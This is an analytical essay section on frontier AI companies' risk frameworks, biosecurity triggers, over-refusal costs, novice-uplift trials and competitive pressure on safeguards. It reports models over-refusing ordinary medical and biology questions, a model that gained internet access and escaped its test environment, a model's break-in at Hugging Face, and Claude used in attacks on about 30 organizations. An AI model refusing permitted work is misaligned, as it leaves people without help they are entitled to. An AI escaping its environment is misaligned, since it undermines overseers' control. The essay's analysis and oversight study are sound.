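The 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed check of the companies' promises. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how the company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

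Their ideal links a measure of how dangerous a model is becoming to a measure of how well the safeguards work. A company might promise, for example, that if a model answers half of a set of expert virology questions, its filters will stop 99 percent of attempts to misuse that knowledge. Both numbers should be based on a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm the company will accept, because without one nobody can work out how early a warning should come. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating such a limit.

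Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, while Anthropic scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. A company that followed the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most companies could do much better by copying one another.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily judge such changes unless the company lists and explains them, but not that every change was wrong.

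The study is limited because the researchers scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to use their own judgment. Several companies have also rewritten their frameworks since then.

### Whether immature science justifies flexibility

In developers' defence, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that these frameworks have to prepare for capabilities and risks "that have not yet emerged". Aviation's rules, by contrast, draw on decades of accidents. A developer that commits to a test and a safeguard years ahead may find that the test measures the wrong thing, and would then have to either follow a bad rule or break a promise.

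Researchers outside the companies describe the same problem. Liu and colleagues warn that their benchmark results may not translate into real help for an attacker, and that people with stronger methods might get better performance from the models. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

But their results suggest that this defense is strong for risk analysis and weak for governance. On risk analysis, even a company that combined everyone's best practices would have scored only 28 percent. Nobody in the industry had shown how to do this well, as one would expect if the science is immature. On governance, the same combination would have scored 75 percent, while the median was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic had documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

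Even without better biology tests, companies can appoint an auditor, name the person who can block a release and explain why they removed a commitment. Anthropic showed that the last of these is practical when it gave a reason in its changelog for narrowing the insider threats covered by ASL-3.

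## False alarms, missed warnings and where to set the trigger

A developer that acts on an alert may be guarding against a harmless model, and one that waits may learn too late that its model was dangerous. How many false alarms it should accept to avoid one missed danger depends on what each costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, L the harm to expect from such a model without safeguards, r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C what the safeguards cost. On average they prevent harm worth p × r × L, so they are worthwhile when that is more than C, which means when

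p > C / (rL)

Suppose that 10 percent of new models have a dangerous capability, and that a test flags 90 percent of those models and 30 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 270 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 25 percent chance (90 in 360) of being dangerous, up from 10 percent before the test, and three in four alarms are false.

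Acting on these alerts can still be right. If C is 1, r is 0.5 and L is 20, the cut-off is 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10 percent. Acting on each alert costs 1 and prevents harm worth 0.25 × 0.5 × 20 = 2.5 on average. A critic can't conclude that the trigger is too sensitive just by counting false alarms, because that count leaves out the harm prevented.

Most of the false alarms result from the low base rate, the share of models that are dangerous. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one here, so a moderate error rate among safe models produces more alerts than all the dangerous models do. The base rate should rise as models improve. If half of new models had the capability, three in four alarms from the same test would be true.

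The answer changes if safeguards are burdensome or don't work well. If C rises to 3, perhaps because the developer has to withhold some features, the cut-off rises to 30 percent and an alert no longer justifies acting. If C keeps its original value but r falls to 0.15, the cut-off is 33 percent, which is also too high for an alert to justify acting. The value of r could fall that far if the filters are easy to get round, or if an attacker can get the same help from another model.

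### How sensitive the trigger should be

Developers can usually choose how sensitive to make a trigger. The table compares three settings of the invented test across 1,000 models. Each total is the cost of safeguards plus the remaining harm.

| Trigger | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Alerts that are false | Total cost | Total if C = 3 | Total if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
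| Strict | 60% | 5% | 43% | 1,505 | 1,715 | 7,105 |
| Middle | 90% | 30% | 75% | 1,460 | 2,180 | 5,860 |
| Loose | 99% | 70% | 86% | 1,739 | 3,197 | 5,779 |
| No safeguards on any model | – | – | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Safeguards on every model | – | – | – | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The middle setting is cheapest in the original example, even though most of its alerts are false. The strict trigger makes more sense when safeguards are expensive, and the loose one when the possible harm is larger. A company that wants a loose trigger therefore has good reason to make its safeguards cheaper first.

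### When nobody knows the size of the harm

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of L, and nobody has a good estimate for biological weapons. If L could be anything from 2 to 2,000, the cut-off in the example could be anything from 100 percent down to 0.1 percent. Someone applying the rule could therefore justify safeguards on every model by choosing a large enough L, or on none by choosing a small one.

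The rule can also be used to work out how large L must be to justify acting. At p = 25 percent and r = 0.5, the harm has to be more than 8 times the cost of the safeguards, or more than $80 million if they cost $10 million. An attack doing $100 billion of damage would far exceed that if it were certain, but L also includes the chance that anyone carries it out. The safeguards are therefore worth the money if an unguarded, capable model adds more than about 1 chance in 1,250 of such an attack. Informed people could disagree about whether it does, but the calculation gives them a somewhat more specific question to argue about.

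Experts do not assume that harm rises in proportion to ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future laboratory trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### What the safeguards cost

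The cost of running filters has fallen fast. After its first prototype refused too much, Anthropic built classifiers that added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a design that refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a simpler classifier that checked whole exchanges. OpenAI's monitoring of its own training and testing is still far more expensive to run.

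A refusal rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most often. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and refuses 0.05 percent of them, or 500. If only 5,000 of the million concern biology and all the refusals fall on those, users asking about biology have one request in ten refused.

Outside testing of Claude Fable 5 suggests that something like this happens. Anthropic reports that its biology and chemistry safeguards for this model affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found much higher refusal rates on ordinary medical questions. The refused questions included standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and the anatomy and pharmacology that medical students revise for exams. The researchers could see only the model's answers, so they could not tell whether the classifier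 was blocking material well outside its stated scope or a safeguard Anthropic had not described was responsible.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a smaller test by two researchers. They asked several models how a plant compound called saponin helps remove human cells from a patient's sample, so that the DNA of any microbes is easier to read. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A notice in the product explained that the model was more capable than its predecessor and had stronger safeguards as a result. Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four models with published weights. The molecular biologist who had written the question gave the best open models 85 percent and Opus 5 75 percent. It was only one question, but here the safeguard inconvenienced a researcher without keeping the information from anyone.

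A filter can block legitimate work and still miss threats. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on routine biology research and disguised threats. The agents refused a significant share of the routine work and missed many of the threats. Refusals tended to depend on a request's wording, so an agent might refuse a harmless task that contained an alarming keyword and overlook a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. Such a filter raises C and lowers r in the rule, and both changes raise the cut-off.

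Across 52 models, *BioTIER* (2026) found that models can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. The share of dangerous questions refused differed by over 90 percentage points between models, which means many developers could improve r without much damage to legitimate work. These results also mean that a raw refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore adds 15 prompts that any model ought to refuse, to show whether a model that refuses often is refusing the right things.

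Cybersecurity defenders need much of the same help as attackers, because someone testing a hospital's network has to write a working attack on it. Sending defenders' riskier requests to a weaker model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, hinders them less than a refusal would, but the burden accumulates for people who do this work all day.

### Why Deep Think's lower score proves little

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the model that prompted Google's first CBRN alert, scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while remaining safe. This drop looks like a measure of the alert's downside. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model sometimes refused harmless requests, and it counts those refusals as failures to follow instructions.

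It is unclear how much of the drop came from the CBRN safeguards. Google did not report how much of it was over-refusal, or how many of the refused requests concerned weapons. The two models also differed in other ways. Deep Think used new kinds of reinforcement learning and considered several lines of reasoning at once. Google had also made it stricter in general. It broke content rules on text, which cover subjects such as harassment, hate speech and bad medical advice, at a rate 16.3 points lower than the other model. A model that had become more cautious about all of these subjects would refuse more harmless requests even without CBRN safeguards.

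A fair test would compare the same model's answers to the same harmless biology questions with the CBRN safeguards on and off. It would cost little to run and would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

### Trusted access

If a safeguard mainly hinders people in a few identifiable professions, a developer can reduce the burden by verifying who they are and loosening the restrictions for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do this in some form. For example, *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, describes giving trusted researchers Google DeepMind's latest systems to speed up vaccine design.

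In the earlier example, where C was 3 and the cut-off was 30 percent, suppose that vetting restores half of the lost value. C falls to 1.5 and the cut-off to 15 percent, so an alert at 25 percent again justifies acting. Vetting also gives attackers a way in, because they may steal an account or pass the checks. If that reduces r from 0.5 to 0.4, the cut-off rises to 19 percent, which still leaves the developer better off.

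Vetting works best for people who already have a recognized employer. A student, a small clinic or a laboratory in a country where the developer has no partners may wait a long time for approval or never get it. A credential also shows only that someone is a scientist, not what they will use the model for. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research.

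Restricting a tool also protects people only if outsiders can't easily make their own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate specialized biology software from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which would weaken schemes that rely on keeping such software closed.

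### Were the biology alarms of 2025 right?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added biological safeguards to a model without proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon. The best evidence on whether the safeguards were needed comes from a laboratory trial that summer, which compared novices using models and the internet with novices using the internet alone. Panoplia Laboratories, now called Active Site, ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it.

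The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were given no protocols and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
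| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

A slightly smaller share of the group with models completed all three core tasks, the main measure, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Only the difference in the last row of the table was significant. The group with models also finished the cell task about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* pools all the tasks and estimates that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

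The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn many novices into capable virologists. Its participants had access to Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. The trial's upper estimate is just below the limit of 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic's limit applied to written plans, but the trial gives some reason to think that the alarm over Opus 4 was false. Google's later analysis gives some reason to think the same about Deep Think.

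The trial's headline results are less decisive than they appear because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

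The developers had to decide before the results existed, so whether they were right to act is a separate question from whether the models were dangerous. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of people without them. A developer that shared this view had good reason to put p well above 10 percent. The safeguards were also fairly narrow, and each company could have loosened them later. Under the rule, the decisions look sound even if all three alarms were false.

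### Later studies that found more uplift

Novices gain much more on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, their accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to over 17 percent with models. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of those percentages. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. About 90 percent showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. They often did worse than a model alone, so they probably weren't using the models as well as they could have.

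Models gave no benefit in just one task, where the group without them did slightly better. For that task, the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method. Models seem to help novices partly by enabling them to find the right source.

Amazon's results fall in between. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to plan attacks, some with an unreleased Amazon model and some with only public tools. Another group planned without the model and then revised their work with it, which separates help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. Some of the model's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift in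 the plans only for radiological weapons.

Some researchers doubt that a lack of laboratory skill protects people as much as the trial seemed to show. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the novices working without models learned to grow cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult.

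### What an old result shows about a new model

A finding that a model is harmful is better evidence about later models than a finding that it is safe. If the models of 2025 had made novices much more successful, better models would presumably do so too. The 2025 models didn't, so the risk from better models depends on why they didn't and whether that reason still applies.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND to re-examine participants' notebooks and chat logs from the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several fragments, only some of them correct. According to the notebooks, only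 33 people used the right fragments in their final attempt, and 4 of those used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did.

The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore up to 41 percent, not the 21 percent implied by the original count. Much of the failure came from choosing the wrong fragments and methods, which is work done on a screen, and the models had often given bad advice on these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, part of the barrier found in the trial came from weaknesses in the models, and these are smaller in newer models.

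*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Newer tests assess whether a model can contribute to research, rather than only supply information. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes OpenAI asking its model to predict the results of unpublished experiments, and an outside company measuring how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. A simulation, though, leaves out the manual work that most of the novices failed at.

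Settling the matter would require repeating the trial with current models, and such trials are slow. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), reports that the original trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author proposes a new trial about every six months, to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each model are still being interpreted correctly. That would work for hosted models, whose safeguards a developer can still tighten, but not for models whose weights have been published.

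Developers under time pressure use smaller studies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one from November in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model or the existing Kimi K3. The study involved no laboratory work and was too small to produce a statistically significant result. Reflection was still at an early stage of its own laboratory trials, which it intends for more capable models.

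### Warnings that never come

A missed warning is harder to study than a false alarm because nobody has a reason to look until something goes wrong. A warning can be missed when a model's ability jumps by more than the safety buffer between two assessments. A developer can also misjudge a model it has already seen, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face.

Making the trigger more sensitive would help in those cases, but it would not catch a danger that no test covers. When Google assessed Deep Think, its own staff did not ask the model open-ended questions about chemical weapons, and relied on outside testers and multiple-choice questions for chemistry. The laboratory trial covered novices making a known virus. METR's author points out that it would be substantially harder to study whether models help teams of experts design new weapons, because experts are hard to recruit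 and success is hard to define.

A danger that has no threshold cannot set off an alert. For example, Amazon's study confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, which neither OpenAI's main thresholds nor Anthropic's cover. The companies may have their priorities right, since the study tested only one model and a radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

People can also do serious damage with models that are below every threshold. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyberattacks and discovered the campaign by monitoring accounts. Attackers can combine models, using one for research and another for code, but developers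 usually assess each model by itself.

Some of this is deliberate, because thresholds for mass casualties are meant to exclude lesser crimes. A company that raised an alert for every model that could help a thief would be raising alerts all the time. Someone still has to be responsible for the harm from those crimes, which means monitoring use and investigating incidents regardless of how a model scored before release.

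### Do false alarms erode trust?

If most alarms are false, people may stop taking them seriously. Executives could start treating alerts as a formality, and researchers frustrated by refusals could move to models without safeguards. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and other warning systems offer some evidence about how strong it is.

For many years, about three in four tornado warnings in the United States were false, the same share as in the invented example. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people than they otherwise would have. Similarly, hospital bedside monitors sound needlessly so often that nurses become slower to respond.

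False alarms don't always make people ignore later warnings. Dow and Cutter (*Crying Wolf*, 1998) studied coastal residents in the Carolinas who had been through two hurricane threats within a few months, and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated the next time. Hurricanes are rare and people can follow the forecast for days, so they can see why officials gave the order. By contrast, a nurse who hears hundreds of alarms in a shift can't investigate each one.

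Like hurricanes, alerts about AI models are infrequent. Each company has a few a year, so specialists have time to examine each one. Unlike with hurricanes, outsiders seldom learn whether an alarm was false or, as with Deep Think, why the developer thinks it was. The filters that follow an alert are more like the bedside monitor in how often they go off. A biologist may run into them several times a day, and each wrong refusal is a small reason to distrust the whole system.

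Defenders of early triggers reply that the damage depends on what an alarm makes people do. If each alert led a company to withhold its model, a few false ones would discredit the practice. A graded response asks for less when the evidence is weak. With L still at 20, invented costs for three responses give these ranges:

| Response | C | r | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 to 13 percent |
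| Narrow filters | 1 | 0.5 | 13 to 88 percent |
| Withholding the model | 8 | 0.9 | Above 88 percent |

An alert at 25 percent would lead to narrow filters, while weaker evidence would lead to monitoring that most users would never notice. Deploying safeguards early also gives developers time to reduce wrong refusals before the safeguards become essential, according to the METR piece.

With graded responses, a company under pressure can always find a reason to stay with the mildest one. Fixing in advance which evidence leads to which response would make that harder. Stating how strong the evidence is would also help. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found in an experiment that adding a probability to a forecast made people more likely to follow the advice, and helped more than slightly reducing false alarms. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI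 usually publish a verdict, such as "CCL not reached", without a probability that it is wrong.

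## Competitive pressure on precautionary safeguards

A developer that adds safeguards to a model that may be harmless immediately has to refuse some customers and use computing power on filters, and it may have to delay a release. The safeguards lower the chance of an attack that might never have happened, and most of that benefit goes to people who have never used the developer's products. A rival may release a similar model without the safeguards and attract customers annoyed by the filters.

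These costs are easier to bear once tests have confirmed the capability. In the previous section's example, narrow filters cost the same in both cases, but they prevent harm worth 10 when the danger is certain and 2.5 on average after an alert that is right a quarter of the time. Confirmation also makes it harder for the rival to go without safeguards, because a company that knowingly releases a dangerous model can expect lawsuits and blame. While the evidence is unclear, the rival can truthfully say that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous.

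### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers have similar models that have both just set off an early warning. Each must choose whether to add safeguards without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoffs in invented units, and the other's are the same.

| | Rival acts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.5 | −2 |
| Hold back | g | 0 |

If both developers adopt the safeguards, each gains a little, perhaps because customers and governments trust the industry more. If only one adopts them, it loses 2, and the other gains g, the value of the customers and time it wins.

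If g is more than 0.5, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both hold back and get nothing, although each would have got 0.5 if both had acted.

If g is less than 0.5, a developer that is sure its rival will act does better to act too. But it still does better to hold back if the rival does, so the developers can get stuck with no safeguards even though both would prefer to have them. What they lack in this case is confidence in each other, and they need a lot of it. If q is the probability that the rival acts, acting is worth 0.5q − 2(1 − q) on average and holding back is worth gq, so a developer should act only if

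q > 2 / (2.5 − g)

When g is 0.3, the developer must be 91 percent sure that its rival will also act. Even when g is zero, it must be 80 percent sure, because the loss from acting alone is so large. Less burdensome safeguards lower this threshold considerably. If the loss from acting alone is 0.2 instead of 2, the developer needs to be only 50 percent sure when g is 0.3.

Real developers play this game several times a year, which should help sustain cooperation. Suppose g is 1 and a developer that fails to act once gets no cooperation afterwards. It gains an extra 0.5 now and loses 0.5 in every later round, so it should keep acting if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This only works if each company can see what the other did. A company can test a rival's public filter, but it can't inspect the rival's security. A company that expects to gain a permanent lead also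 has less reason to care about later rounds, and AI that speeds up AI research makes that expectation more plausible.

### What is known about the size of g

Nobody has measured g, and it must vary a lot between safeguards. It is probably largest when a safeguard takes time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay.

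A narrow filter gives a rival much less of an advantage, since most users never notice it. Those who do can easily switch to another model, as the biologist with the saponin question could. But a rival gains from these customers only if it can serve them. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for its Astra model had strained its computing capacity.

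A company can also benefit from adopting safeguards first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. If this is common, a company that acts alone is at less of a disadvantage than it seems, and companies that hold back lose recruits.

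Amodei has an obvious stake in this account and gives no figures for the effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to get hired. Mowshowitz also objects that a company that stays at the front to set an example makes its competitors move faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added their precautionary biological safeguards within about three months of each other, without any public agreement to act together. This suggests that g is small for filters. But for a delay of several months, g could easily be large enough to make holding back the better choice.

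### What the companies promise about rivals

Google DeepMind writes in its framework that there are "certain mitigations whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It argues that its own safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. This applies especially to security. For models that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, it recommends the fourth level of RAND's security scale, but emphasizes that the whole field must adopt this level.

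Google also makes an allowance for cases where similar models are public and have few safeguards, because then "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This allowance covers models past a misuse threshold, but Google does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for releasing a model that could speed up AI research. Google may also accept security below its recommended level at any threshold, for instance if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

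OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause with more conditions. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, reasoning that the rival has already raised the risk and limited what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also commits to staying more protective than the rival.

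Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

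Anthropic claimed that a pause could make the world less safe, as well as hurt its business. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. If a company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and a 60 percent chance if someone else does, then by its own estimate stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can believe this about itself. If three companies each think they are the most careful, all three will keep going, even though at least two of them are wrong.

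The old promise to act regardless of rivals was worth keeping if g is below 0.5, because a believable promise of that kind removes the doubt that stops rivals from acting too. If g is above 0.5, the promise only gives rivals the gain. Anthropic evidently thought g was above 0.5. Critics pointed to the effect on everyone else's promises, and thezvi reports the reaction as "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic could have promised to pause if its main rivals did the same, which would not have put it at a disadvantage while they were racing and would have given each of them a reason to stop.

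### Whether one more similar model matters

Suppose five developers have equally capable models and four of them have no filters. The fifth prevents little harm by adding one, since an attacker it refuses can use any of the others. Each of the other four can correctly make the same argument about its own model, even though together the developers are responsible for all of the harm.

Developers can also use the argument to justify weakening good safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 40 percent, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 41 percent and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Google has no such requirement to stay more protective than the weakest developer.

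Defenders of the marginal-risk argument can reply that a safeguard that doesn't affect attackers helps no one. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere and safeguards prevent only 5 percent of the harm, the cut-off in the previous section's example rises from 10 to 100 percent, so the safeguards are not worth having even for a model that is certainly dangerous. The vaccine researcher still faces refusals. Strict filters may even make things worse by sending suspicious users to a service that doesn't monitor them.

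This is a good argument about a single release, but it depends on rivals' behavior staying fixed. Companies watch each other, as Amodei's recruitment story suggests, so a developer that loosens its safeguards changes what the next one will regard as normal. The comparison with rivals can also go out of date. A rival that runs its model on its own servers could tighten its filters next week, and a developer that had loosened its own in response to the rival's earlier filters would then have the weaker safeguards.

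The argument that similar models are already available is mostly useful to companies that are catching up. The developer with the most capable model can't make it, because no similar models are available.

Google and OpenAI both measure uplift against fixed baselines, so a careless rival does not make their own models look less dangerous. The rival affects only how much protection they think a dangerous model needs. This keeps competition from distorting the finding and lets outsiders see when a company has decided to protect a dangerous model less. It would work better if both companies had to publish the comparison. OpenAI has promised to announce an adjustment, but Google could make one in a safety case that nobody outside the company reads.

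### Open models that trail by months

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when the other model has published weights, because its developer can't add safeguards later. If an open model can already guide a novice through making a weapon, filters on an equally capable hosted model protect very few people.

Open models usually arrive later than comparable closed ones. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates trail the American frontier by up to a year. If the lag is eight months, safeguards on a newly dangerous model provide about eight months before an equivalent without them appears. During that time, defenders can fix software, stockpile medical supplies or improve the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls such a period a "defenders window", according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

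If open models will soon catch up with a developer's new model, the developer has a reason to build safeguards early. If it releases the model, waits for proof of the danger and then needs two months to build safeguards, the model goes without them for those two months and however long the proof took. Two months is a quarter of an eight-month lag, but only a twelfth of a two-year one. The lag also limits how long each safeguard is useful. Once an open model has caught up, a filter on the older capability is just as burdensome but prevents less harm, so a developer might reasonably relax it and concentrate on what only its newest model can do.

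Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects open models to "increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available". Yet he wants frontier safety requirements to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, and warns against turning them into a policy on open weights, because most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than on being the best. This describes their market position accurately, but a capability threshold is a fixed level of ability, so a model that reaches it eight months after the leader can do the same harm. By then, its developer might no longer count as a frontier laboratory. Rules that cover only the leaders would therefore only delay models without safeguards, unless followers also stage their releases, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

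### What developers gave up in 2026

In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources toward safety. OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and the still unconfirmed evidence about Astra, so the pause was partly precautionary.

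The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, and its popularity caused the shortage of computing capacity. The company had delayed research that might have benefited it later, which is a smaller sacrifice than withholding a finished product.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. During the pause, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Under such a rule, a developer would have to justify continuing rather than justify pausing. OpenAI has since run its frontier training without live internet access, so some of the competitive disadvantage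 has continued beyond the pause.

These pauses show that a leading developer will bear a loss without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But both came after a model had escaped its test environment, when the danger was no longer hypothetical and another incident would have been very damaging. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a similar loss because of a high test score alone.

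Google's commitment to hold back models without adequate safeguards is still mostly untested. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said that if a model were reaching a CCL and the company lacked appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". She added that no model had reached that point (Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*). Google later found that it could not rule out two CCLs for Gemini 4 Argon, judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model. The release is consistent with King's statement but doesn't show what Google would do if safeguards weren't ready. Her statement also doesn't cover models that have reached only an alert threshold. Google may consider rivals' weaker safeguards when it decides which mitigations are appropriate, so its commitment becomes easier to meet as other companies' safeguards weaken.

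Anthropic provided the clearest case of a company slowing its own work as a precaution. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

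Nine months earlier, Anthropic had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That argument is compatible with a voluntary delay, since a company can choose a short pause without promising a long one it might regret. Better security also protects Anthropic's lead, because a thief who took the weights would catch up at once. But rivals can't rely on a voluntary delay in advance, as they could on a promise, because they learn of it only when the company announces it.

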